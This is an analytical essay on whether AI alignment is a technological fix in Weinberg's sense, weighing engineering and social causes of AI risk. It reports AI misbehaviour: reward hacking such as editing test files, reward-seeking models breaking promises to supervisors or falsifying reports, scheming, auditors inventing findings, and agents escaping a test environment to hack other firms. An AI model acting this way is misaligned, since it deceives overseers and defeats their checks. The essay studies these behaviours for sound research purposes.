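# Technology-Created Hazards, Social Problems, and Whether AI Alignment Is a Technological Fix

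## What a technological fix is and why critics object to it

A technological fix is a device or technique that removes or reduces a problem without first changing people's behaviour or institutions. Examples include street lighting that discourages crime and a desalination plant for a city whose residents will not use less water. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the phrase in 1965 to recommend such solutions, but many later writers have used it as a criticism. Some critics now make much the same criticism of AI alignment, the technical work of making artificial intelligence systems behave as their developers, users or society intend. Some defenders of alignment reply that the criticism does not apply to their work. They say that poverty and war come from how people treat one another, while the danger they work on comes from a machine, as it does in a reactor meltdown or an air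 crash. Judging that reply requires knowing what critics thought was wrong with technological fixes.

### Weinberg's question

Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. By the mid-1960s the federal government had turned its attention to poverty, race relations and decaying cities, and he wanted laboratories like his to help. In *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, the historian Sean Johnston (2018) traces the idea to August 1965. Two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles ended, Weinberg wrote to an assistant to President Johnson and suggested air-conditioning slum dwellings, since riots seemed to happen in the hottest weather. He soon had a cost estimate of $40 million for about 150,000 homes. He admitted to a colleague that the approach was "superficial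 and possibly heartless", but added that it just might work.

The public version came the next year. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether engineers could find quick fixes for social problems. He counted a fix as successful if it eliminated the problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or if it altered the problem enough to make it easier to resolve. The second standard is much easier to meet, and several of his examples meet only that one.

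Weinberg's case rested on his definition of a social problem, which exists "because many people behave, individually, in a socially unacceptable way". Solving one means persuading a great many of them to behave differently, for example to have fewer babies, drive more carefully or give up racial prejudice. He called this work social engineering and counted law, education and moral teaching among its tools. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to go after atomic energy, organising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison. Weinberg had noted in an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), that each scientist had to choose only once whether to work on the bomb, not at every new experiment. So it matters both how many people must decide and how often. It is also easier to tell when a technological problem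 has been solved. A hydrogen bomb goes off or it doesn't, whereas nobody can say when the renewal of a city is complete.

This argument doesn't depend on the fix being a machine. A device that millions of people had to use faithfully every day would be nearly as hard to make work as moral persuasion. The definition is also narrower than it looks, because it treats the whole problem as one of individual conduct. The sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer, whom Johnston quotes, complained in 1975 that Weinberg was insensitive to the social structure behind a problem like poverty.

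Weinberg thought the most important fix was the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a clinician places in the womb, where it works for years. A woman using it needs to decide only once, whereas a woman on the pill has to stay motivated every day, and a lapse can undo a month of care. According to his lecture, the Indian government was supplying five million devices a year and hoped to bring annual births down from 20 million to 13 million. Five million insertions could not prevent seven million births in a single year, so the goal depended on devices working for more than one year. Weinberg acknowledged that the device dealt with only part of the problem where men measured their manliness by the number of their children. Johnston points out that the device always involves a medical authority, so it moves some control from the user to the expert.

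Water was a clearer example. By Weinberg's figures, the United States had plenty overall, with 1,100 billion gallons running off the land each day and people consuming about 100 billion. Shortages were local, and people made them worse by wasting water or by moving to California for the climate. A social engineer would ask them to use less or stay where they were. Weinberg proposed to get more from the sea, which would take water from nobody. Cities such as Los Angeles then paid 20 to 25 cents per thousand gallons. Distilling that much fresh water from seawater takes a physical minimum of about 3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about half a cent at the 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour he expected from very large reactors. That left some 19 cents for the stills, the pipes and the energy that any real plant wastes. He had little doubt that huge plants would stand on many dry coasts within ten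 to twenty years. The Soviet Union, Japan and India did build small nuclear desalting plants. Weinberg went on to propose a larger scheme, in which giant reactors would irrigate deserts and make fertiliser. Although the fix required few decisions, it still needed the government's support, and Johnston records that the Johnson administration did not pursue it.

### What the critics object to

Weinberg anticipated most of the criticism. Near the end of the 1966 article, he set out the objections social engineers would raise to technological fixes and agreed with them, writing, "Technology will never replace social engineering." He had been bolder in a private letter of 1965, quoted by Johnston, in which he wondered whether technology would "make social science obsolete". His published concession covers four separate claims, which need different evidence. There is also a further objection that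 he did not concede.

Newberry writes in the encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix* that ethicists generally worry that a fix masks the symptoms of a problem and leaves its causes alone. One of his examples is freely prescribing psychotropic drugs to children who disrupt lessons. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni had answered this kind of complaint in 1968. Critics said that better street lighting only moved crime to other streets, and Etzioni pointed out that nobody knew whether it did. He added that society often has to choose between treating a symptom and treating nothing. This last argument works only when no cure for the cause is available.

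Fixes may also be partial and short-lived. Weinberg himself called them "incomplete and metastable", with the peace imposed by hydrogen bombs in mind. In physics, a metastable state is one that holds only until something disturbs it.

Critics also object that fixes create new problems. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, blamed the interstate highways for much of the decay of American cities, and described a "band-aid society" that lays one fix over another. Burns and Studer had gone further, arguing that he worked mainly on problems that earlier fixes had caused. Weinberg did not dispute that fixes cause new problems, but he denied that only technological ones do. For example, the United States had lowered its speed limit to 55 miles per hour to save oil. Weinberg thought the change probably also saved 10,000 lives a year, but it took time from every driver. A more efficient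 car would have saved the oil without making trips longer.

Putting a fix in place also means paying for it, permitting it and persuading people to live with it. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner and a technological optimist, warned that earlier projects on the scale of Weinberg's reactor-and-farm complexes had been "dismal failures" because they had not dealt with laws, customs, education and marketing. By 1978 Weinberg had come to a similar view of nuclear power, that it would need both technology and social engineering. He observed that reactors will contain as much radioactivity in 500 years as they do today, so keeping them safe requires institutions that last. His model was the corps of professionals who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

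The objection Weinberg did not accept is that a technical remedy, or the prospect of one, reduces effort on other remedies, an effect called displacement. Newberry reports the charge that nuclear deterrence weakens people's resolve to address the causes of war through diplomacy, and asks whether giving pupils pills excuses parents and teachers from their duties. Weinberg expected the reverse, writing in 1966 that technology would "buy time" for slower social change. The two sides disagree about what people do after a fix has eased the pressure but before anyone has dealt with the cause, and no definition can settle that question. This objection matters more than the others because a partial, temporary fix is still worth having if other efforts continue alongside it, but one that reduces those efforts may do more harm than good.

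### Solutionism in computing

These objections all take the problem as given and concern the fix's effect on it. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess objected to how people frame the problem in the first place. As Johnston recounts in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018), Naess argued that people who rely on technical solutions tend to frame problems narrowly and to favour present ways of life. In software, this habit is usually called solutionism, the subject of a 2013 book by the writer Evgeny Morozov. It means treating a problem as technical and solvable without asking whether it is either.

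*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes this point to computer scientists who try to make machine-learning software, which derives its rules from data, treat people fairly. One of the five common errors it describes is the "solutionism trap", the failure to see that "the best solution to a problem may not involve technology". A researcher who starts with a program and gradually considers more of its social setting never reaches a point at which to ask whether anyone should build the program. The paper's running example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, which judges consult when they decide whom to release before trial. Engineers can adjust the scores to limit racial disparity. But missing court may be largely a sign of being poor, judges may follow the scores selectively or not at all, and a court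 system could instead presume release for people charged with non-violent crimes and do without the scores. Selbst and colleagues do not rule out building such a tool, but they want designers to decide first whether it is appropriate. Weinberg had noticed the same mechanism in 1966 but did not find it alarming. He wrote that a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" often helps people focus on a problem, and he doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about running out of energy if they had not had nuclear power as a solution.

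Others have since made the same criticism of AI safety. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, stress the limits of technical methods for keeping AI systems safe. For example, a decision tool in a public service may use a fair algorithm and still need a channel for complaints and laws that someone enforces. Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, objects more directly that the field treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) as inevitable, neglects the institutional power that shapes its research, and relies on closed circles of experts for governance. All three objections could still apply even if researchers had an alignment technique that worked perfectly.

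### Alignment and AI risk

AI risk is the chance that AI systems will cause harm, from an unfair decision about a job applicant to a catastrophe. Alignment deals with one source of that risk, the gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. The gap arises because developers train these systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. In one common method, developers let the system try things, then score the results and adjust the system to raise its scores. The scores can be a poor measure of what the developers want.

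In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program ended up circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It never finished the race but outscored human players by about a fifth. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the program to do this or told it to.

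Alignment researchers worry that AI systems capable of real damage will act in ways their designers did not intend, as AI systems have already done in video games, where no one gets hurt. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe the field's aim as developing techniques to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm, and add that every such technique may well fail under some conditions.

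The boat does not appear to be a social problem in Weinberg's first sense, because no large group of people was behaving badly and the remedy was a better way of scoring. But Weinberg later widened his definition of a fix. By 1978 he held that the problem behind a fix "may itself have arisen from a misused or a deficient technology", and he gave highway deaths as an example, though he still called them a social problem. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues for separating AI's technological problems from the economic problems it makes worse, and proposes taxation, antitrust enforcement and other reforms for the economic ones. People who think alignment escapes the old critique of technological fixes need some such separation to hold. Critics based that critique on poverty, war and birth control, which leaves open whether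 it also applies to a danger that a machine creates.

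## The case that alignment is safety engineering, not a fix for a social problem

A bad scoring rule sent the boat in CoastRunners round in circles, and a better one would have stopped it. Many alignment researchers think the dangers they work on have the same kind of origin, with far more at stake than a video game. The exemption argument turns this thought into a reply to the critics of technological fixes:

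1. The critique applies only where someone aims a device at a problem whose cause lies in people's conduct or institutions.
2. The hazard that alignment addresses lies in how trained AI systems behave.
3. So a technical remedy acts on the cause of the problem, as a stronger wing spar or a reactor's containment building does, and the critique does not apply.

The first premise must include the word "only". If the critique also covered some dangers that machines create, showing that a danger comes from a machine would not exempt alignment from the critique.

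Hardly anyone has written out the full argument, but its parts appear separately, mostly in work on other subjects. The first premise resembles both the critics' own complaint that fixes mask symptoms and leave causes alone, and the proposal on Schneier on Security to separate AI's technological problems from its economic ones, though neither says that the critique has no force elsewhere. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) nearly states the second premise. It defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, and calls it "an expected emergent issue" of training systems to trade off competing objectives. Teun van der Weij and colleagues come nearest to the third premise in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They want to find the training pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers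 can "address the root cause".

None of these people says that engineering would be enough. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) described how he thinks people could solve the problem at a technical level, and called its other aspects "also crucially important". The exemption argument is strongest when it claims no more than he does. It is much harder to dismiss as an answer to the charge that alignment treats a symptom and leaves the cause in place than as a promise that good technique will make AI safe. But a remedy that acts on the true cause can still be partial, create new problems or reduce effort on other remedies, and the argument does not answer those objections.

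The two engineering comparisons in the third premise also differ from each other. A stronger spar, the main beam inside a wing, keeps the wing from breaking. A containment building holds in radioactive material after a reactor core has melted, but does not prevent the melting. By a strict standard it treats a symptom, yet few people would dismiss it as a mere technological fix. Alignment researchers work on both kinds of measure. Changing what a developer rewards in training resembles strengthening the spar, while monitoring a finished system for bad behaviour is closer to adding a containment building. The claim that alignment acts on the cause is therefore stronger for training than for monitoring.

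### How training produces behaviour nobody chose

The rest of the argument depends on the second premise, and the evidence for it comes from how developers train these systems. The trial-and-score method behind the boat is called reinforcement learning, and developers also use it for much of the training of today's language models. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores the attempts. Each adjustment makes whatever the high-scoring attempts did more likely, even if no one notices what that was, because the adjustment uses only the score.

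The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a compact rule for one popular algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts, and those attempts score on average Ā above the rest of their group, in standardised units. Each batch of training then raises the weight of that behaviour, on a logarithmic scale, by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

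where κη is a constant of the training recipe. The developer's intentions enter this formula only through the score.

In a hypothetical example, a model is learning to write programs and gets one point for each program that passes its tests. In 2% of attempts, it edits the test file so that the tests always pass. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time. The average score is then about 0.41, and the edited attempts score roughly 1.2 standard deviations above it. Multiplying that by their 2% share gives a small push toward cheating, about 0.024 per batch. But the push makes cheating more common, and by the time it appears in 20% of attempts, the push per batch is about eight times as large. A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement.

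A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur alongside one that is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into a part due to selection, which depends on how closely the trait correlates with success, and a part due to changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. The paper reports a test on features inside a language model during training on school mathematics problems. Whether a feature correlated with reward at the start was associated with the direction in which it later moved, but not with how far. So a developer who rewards correct answers may also strengthen habits that merely accompany them.

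Unwanted lessons of this sort can stay hidden until conditions change. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, which researchers could detect only by moving the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that such agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training conditions, and that the field lacks a principled account of which goals these will be.

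### Models that follow the grader

Nearly every training task has a grader, so a model that works out what the grader rewards, and does that, should score well at programming, mathematics and much else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes it more common. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4.

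Single examples prove little, and reward-seeking is hard to measure. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developer do the same things. The researchers therefore set the two against each other. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the style:

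gap = rate when the grader favours the style and users oppose it − rate when the grader opposes it and users favour it

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers used documents because capable models often treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They also left out any examples of an AI system acting on the preferences, since the model could have imitated them. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither choice was better programming.

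The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four snapshots from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The team made 36 versions of each snapshot, covering three styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots in every pairing that included the grader, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later snapshots had simply absorbed the documents better, those other gaps should have widened too. But the growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

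Another test is more directly relevant to safety. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The rate was 9% when the documents swapped those preferences. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents had not taught it to do so. It mostly stopped after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

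To check that the gap measures something real, Højmark and colleagues also tested models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to pass programming tests by any means, and both had learned to edit the test files. On one style choice, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method did less well on a model that the team had trained to please users. That model still favoured the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome an existing tendency to do so.

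It is uncertain how far the o3 result extends, because it comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after the relevant training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may never have produced reward-seeking, or the set-up may have been poorly tuned, which the original team had warned could cause a null result on a new model. If the first explanation is correct, the second premise needs a qualification, because reinforcement learning can produce the behaviour but does not always do so. That would not weaken the exemption argument much, since a hazard that appears under one training recipe and not under another is a good candidate for an engineering remedy.

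Van der Weij and colleagues are studying what makes the difference, using a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they have tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough, and each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by the same factor. Developers have good reason to vary training because they want a model that can do many things. If the prediction is right, doing so also encourages reward-seeking, even if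 no one behaves badly.

### A developer with no rivals

One way to separate the danger AI itself poses from the danger society adds is to imagine a world with only one developer of advanced AI. The developer means well, has no impatient investors, and can take fifty years over the work. Most of the social pressures that critics blame for AI risk are gone, and the question is whether any danger remains.

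Patience can fix some of the remaining problems. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small case in which safety researchers trained a model to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then rewarded it for correctly identifying behaviour they had planted, and it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Both failures occurred even though the researchers were trying to make AI safer. They got better results with a reward that compared two investigations of the same target, along with practice on targets that had nothing wrong with them. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much larger model, and raised very few false alarms. The remedy was technical and acted on the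 cause, which fits the third premise.

But Rosu and Wang knew what they had planted, so they could tell a true finding from an invented one. The lone developer will not always know the answer beforehand. A model that behaves well because it aims at what the grader rewards will score like one that behaves well for the intended reasons, and another decade of the same tests will not distinguish them. Training against misbehaviour may even make this worse, because the model could learn only more about what the grader rewards. Time helps only if the developer uses it to find a different kind of evidence, for example from the model's inner workings. Until then, releasing the model means taking a chance on how it will act where no grader can check it.

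So a hazard remains even without rivalry and greed. This supports the second premise, and it is hard to explain away by pointing to the motives of AI companies. But it is much weaker evidence of how large a part the hazard plays in the real world, because the imaginary developer can prevent harm by keeping an untrustworthy system switched off for as long as necessary. Real developers compete, and a speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety* argues that, since everyone shares the benefit of avoiding extinction, no one has enough incentive to do the work required. The flaw comes from training, but whether anyone releases a flawed system may depend mostly on the pressures that the thought experiment removed. Someone can also accept that the flaw is technical and still want a political response, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does in calling for a halt to development.

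Even a well-meaning developer with perfect control over a system would have to decide what it should value, and on whose behalf, and no training method can settle that question. OpenAI faced it when it trained models to show beneficial traits and found that the improvement spread beyond the behaviour it had trained. It said that its choice of traits was only a starting point for research, and that deciding which values AI should ultimately embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

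We can also reverse the experiment by keeping the rivals and supposing that every AI system does roughly what its users intend. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that people could still end up with little influence over their lives, or miss a rare chance to coordinate. He compares such an outcome to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. That plan failed because of politics, not the bomb's design. The two versions of the experiment suggest that removing either the social causes or the technical one would leave some of the danger, but they don't show how much.

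### What alignment borrows from engineering

Alignment researchers often compare their work with older fields of safety. Textbook material on AI safety treats it as part of safety engineering and draws lessons from aircraft and nuclear plants, both of which became much safer over several decades. The comparison suggests that a dangerous machine needs good design, and that asking for it is not a way to avoid politics.

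Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021, among colleagues who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor that had to operate in the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had accused people worried about extinction of foolishly rejecting other professions' safety practices. Achiam wanted the field to write hundreds of pages on how systems should behave in various applications and what errors to tolerate.

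As Byrnes describes it, high-reliability engineering starts with knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters, and what conditions it will meet. Engineers then build models that predict the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts. They test the device in heat, cold, vacuum and vibration, more to collect measurements they can compare with the predictions than to see whether it passes. A mismatch means the models left something out. Engineers then run realistic full-scale tests, where possible, and do a great deal of careful checking while building the device.

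Byrnes thinks almost none of this yet works for artificial general intelligence. Engineers can specify that a bridge must stay up and not sway beyond a set limit. It would be much harder to specify what an AI system should do if someone wanted it to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 not even Bezos could have written down how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. The system would be valuable because it could do things that no one had specified. Byrnes argues that listing only what it must not do, such as break the law, would not solve the problem, because a capable system would find loopholes in any list it obeyed to the letter, and nobody knows how to make one reliably obey the spirit of even a single prohibition. One reader pointed out that much safety work on current chatbots consists of writing long specifications. Byrnes's argument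 is about more autonomous systems, so both may be right.

Byrnes still concludes that AI needs the rigour he describes. The solar sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, since no laboratory could reproduce the whole journey. An AI system that could spread around the world and entrench its own power would also have to work the first time. Testing weaker systems along the way would help less than one might hope. He writes that if people worried a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, first testing one with a tenth of the power would not settle whether it would. In a reply to a comment, he makes the same point about cars. Engineers could make a car 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still see it fail at speed in cold rain. To predict how it will perform outside the test conditions, they need to understand why it holds the road.

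This both supports and weakens the exemption argument. Byrnes places the danger in the system itself, and he wants to understand the system well enough for a remedy to act on the cause of the danger. But an engineer can choose a stronger spar because a theory explains how loads bend wings, and Brown and Young report that no comparable theory exists for the goals AI systems acquire. So for now, alignment resembles safety engineering more in its aims than in its methods. Byrnes's list of good practices also includes people who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and organisations that study their near-misses. He says AI companies lack the culture and time for such work, and mostly lack the desire, so the engineering he has in mind would require them to change how they operate.

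### Is safety mostly engineering?

In another forum post, on the relation between engineering and institutions, Garfinkel argued that a technology whose failures harm mainly its own users can't make the world much worse, because people would stop using it. If flying were too dangerous for the benefit it brings, for example, people would stop flying. The serious cases are those in which failures harm outsiders, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Economists call such harm a negative externality.

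Even so, Garfinkel worried less about accidents than about technologies that do great harm while working perfectly. He reasoned that the more unsafe a technology is, the less anyone wants to build or use it. He also thought that removing the harm accidents do to outsiders is largely an engineering problem, which everyone has some incentive to solve, so it should not last forever. He made an exception for cases where people might lose the ability to modify the technology early on, for instance because they were all dead. Byrnes has this case in mind when he says that a system must work the first time. Garfinkel's grounds for optimism are therefore weakest for the kind of accident that worries alignment researchers most.

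The commenter replied that rivalry can make people accept unsafe technology, and gave the example of American bombers that patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. One crashed in Greenland in 1968. Denmark had good reason to want safer flights but could not redesign the bombers, and the United States ignored Denmark's declared nuclear-free zone. The commenter also doubted that safety was largely engineering, unless engineering included what Weinberg would have called social engineering. Checklists, maintenance rules and organisational culture also seemed important, as did arms control in the case of nuclear weapons.

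Garfinkel answered that it depends on the technology. A nuclear weapon is supposed to explode, so many of its dangers come from people deciding to use it when they should not. He thought other accidents were less social, but never entirely non-social, since even a safe bridge needs an organisation to inspect and maintain it. He had just called the problem largely one of engineering, so this was a significant concession. The exemption argument treats a cause as either technical or social, while Garfinkel's answer makes the difference a matter of degree.

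The commenter still objected that the social part seemed substantial in the accident histories they had read, including that of Chernobyl. Better engineering could have prevented some of those accidents but was not always possible at the time, whereas better management of the engineering's known limits usually was. The commenter admitted that these cases were not a representative sample, and it would take a broader record of accidents to show which of the two views was closer to the truth.

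## The case that AI risk has social roots

Garfinkel's commenter thought that rivalry leads people to accept machines they know to be unsafe. Many critics of alignment take the broader view that, although training can produce behaviour nobody chose, the danger comes mainly from how people build AI systems, what they use them for and whom the systems serve. One argument for this view concerns competition, another the harm that obedient systems can do, and a third the disagreement over whom the systems should obey. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

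### Competition and unpaid costs

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger said that no one has enough incentive to prevent extinction. He called safety an expensive common good. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions has to wait for them, and Krueger compared the weeks an organisation now takes to discuss its results with the milliseconds a machine might need.

Krueger imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. If the developer values their own life at $10 million, the risk to it costs them $10 on average, far less than they would gain. But across about eight billion people, the same gamble causes 8,000 deaths on average, or $80 billion of harm at the same value per life. Krueger said he would like to think he would refuse, but that if such systems exist, "we're probably all going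 to die very quickly". One-in-a-million odds don't support that conclusion, since it would take nearly 700,000 such gambles to make extinction more likely than not. Still, the developer has a private incentive to take a gamble that does more expected harm than good, and would have it even without rivals.

Garfinkel had suggested that people lose interest in a technology as it gets more dangerous. Krueger responds with what he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to release a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work before anyone has good reason to trust it, and the incentive to release it becomes very strong. Partial success at alignment could therefore increase the danger for a time.

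Competition adds to the pressure, as a small hypothetical model shows. Four developers share a market, and each earns $25 billion as long as all of them take full care over safety. A developer can trim its testing and release sooner, which wins it $3 billion of business from each rival that has not trimmed. Each developer that trims also adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost every developer $500 billion. One developer's trimming therefore costs each of the four $5 billion on average. A single developer can expect to earn the following:

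| Rivals that trim | Earnings with full safety | Earnings after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25 billion | $29 billion |
| 1 | $17 billion | $21 billion |
| 2 | $9 billion | $13 billion |
| 3 | $1 billion | $5 billion |

Whatever its rivals do, a developer earns $4 billion more by trimming. It has $9 billion more in sales than if it hadn't trimmed, and it bears only $5 billion of the $20 billion in expected losses that its trimming imposes on the four developers. So all four trim, and each can expect $5 billion instead of the $25 billion it could expect if none did. Nobody in the model is reckless or misinformed, and every developer would welcome a rule against trimming that bound all four. These figures exclude any harm to the rest of the world.

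A $5 billion fine would stop the trimming, because it exceeds the $4 billion gain. A technical advance that made careful testing nearly as quick as hasty testing would also work if it cut the sales advantage from $9 billion to less than $5 billion. An advance that only halved the risk from each decision to trim would leave every developer better off, with $15 billion, but it would also make trimming more tempting by raising the private gain to $6.5 billion.

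People inside the AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for the US government to support an international means of slowing AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for situations like the one in the table.

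Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that wants to carry on has a motive to say that its rivals leave it no choice. Companies also sometimes slow down alone. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into other companies. The table leaves out alarm, reputation and fear of lawsuits, which make trimming less attractive. Still, appeals to conscience have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI developer to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that no developer paused, and says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Some may also have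 thought a pause was unnecessary.

The law may obstruct companies that want to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of a subscription. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself.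 In the table, however, individual restraint fails, because a developer that keeps full safety while its three rivals trim earns $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and the rivals go on trimming.

Felstead, a specialist in competition law, had described the legal problem in June. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering any justification. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected a professional association's claim that price competition among engineers would endanger the public, calling this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition law. Felstead also points out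 that a pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties to hold, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

The subscribers may well lose, since public replies to an essay may not amount to an agreement. But the threat of years of litigation can deter a company's lawyers from arrangements a court would have allowed. Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said companies need not wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So the companies have trouble agreeing among themselves and cannot count on the government to impose the rule that, under the model, they should want.

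### Harm from systems that obey

Ending the race would not prevent harm from AI systems that work as their operators want. Korinek and Balwit (2022) make this point in *Aligned with Whom?* by distinguishing direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to anyone else, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

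In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it is making them much more politically polarised, and he carries on. The system does what he wants, so direct alignment holds, but social alignment fails. In a second version, the polarisation dismays Mark. Direct alignment now fails too, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell the two failures apart by inspecting the software.

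Better alignment techniques would help the dismayed Mark, who wants a different system, but they give the indifferent Mark no reason to change anything, because the harm falls on other people. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to governance. Someone has to enforce existing norms when operators break them, and society needs new norms when a new AI capability does harm that no existing norm covers.

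A defender of alignment can reply that direct alignment is all the field promised, and that polarisation is much less serious than a reactor meltdown. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that obedient systems could also cause a catastrophe. He considers artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task, and imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking one to design a virus that could cause a devastating pandemic. A well-aligned system would refuse. But armed forces and open-source developers may set different limits on what their systems will do, and others can remove the limits altogether. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen expects this to remain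 so, because building a system that understands the world is a well-defined task, while people will always disagree about what it should refuse to reveal.

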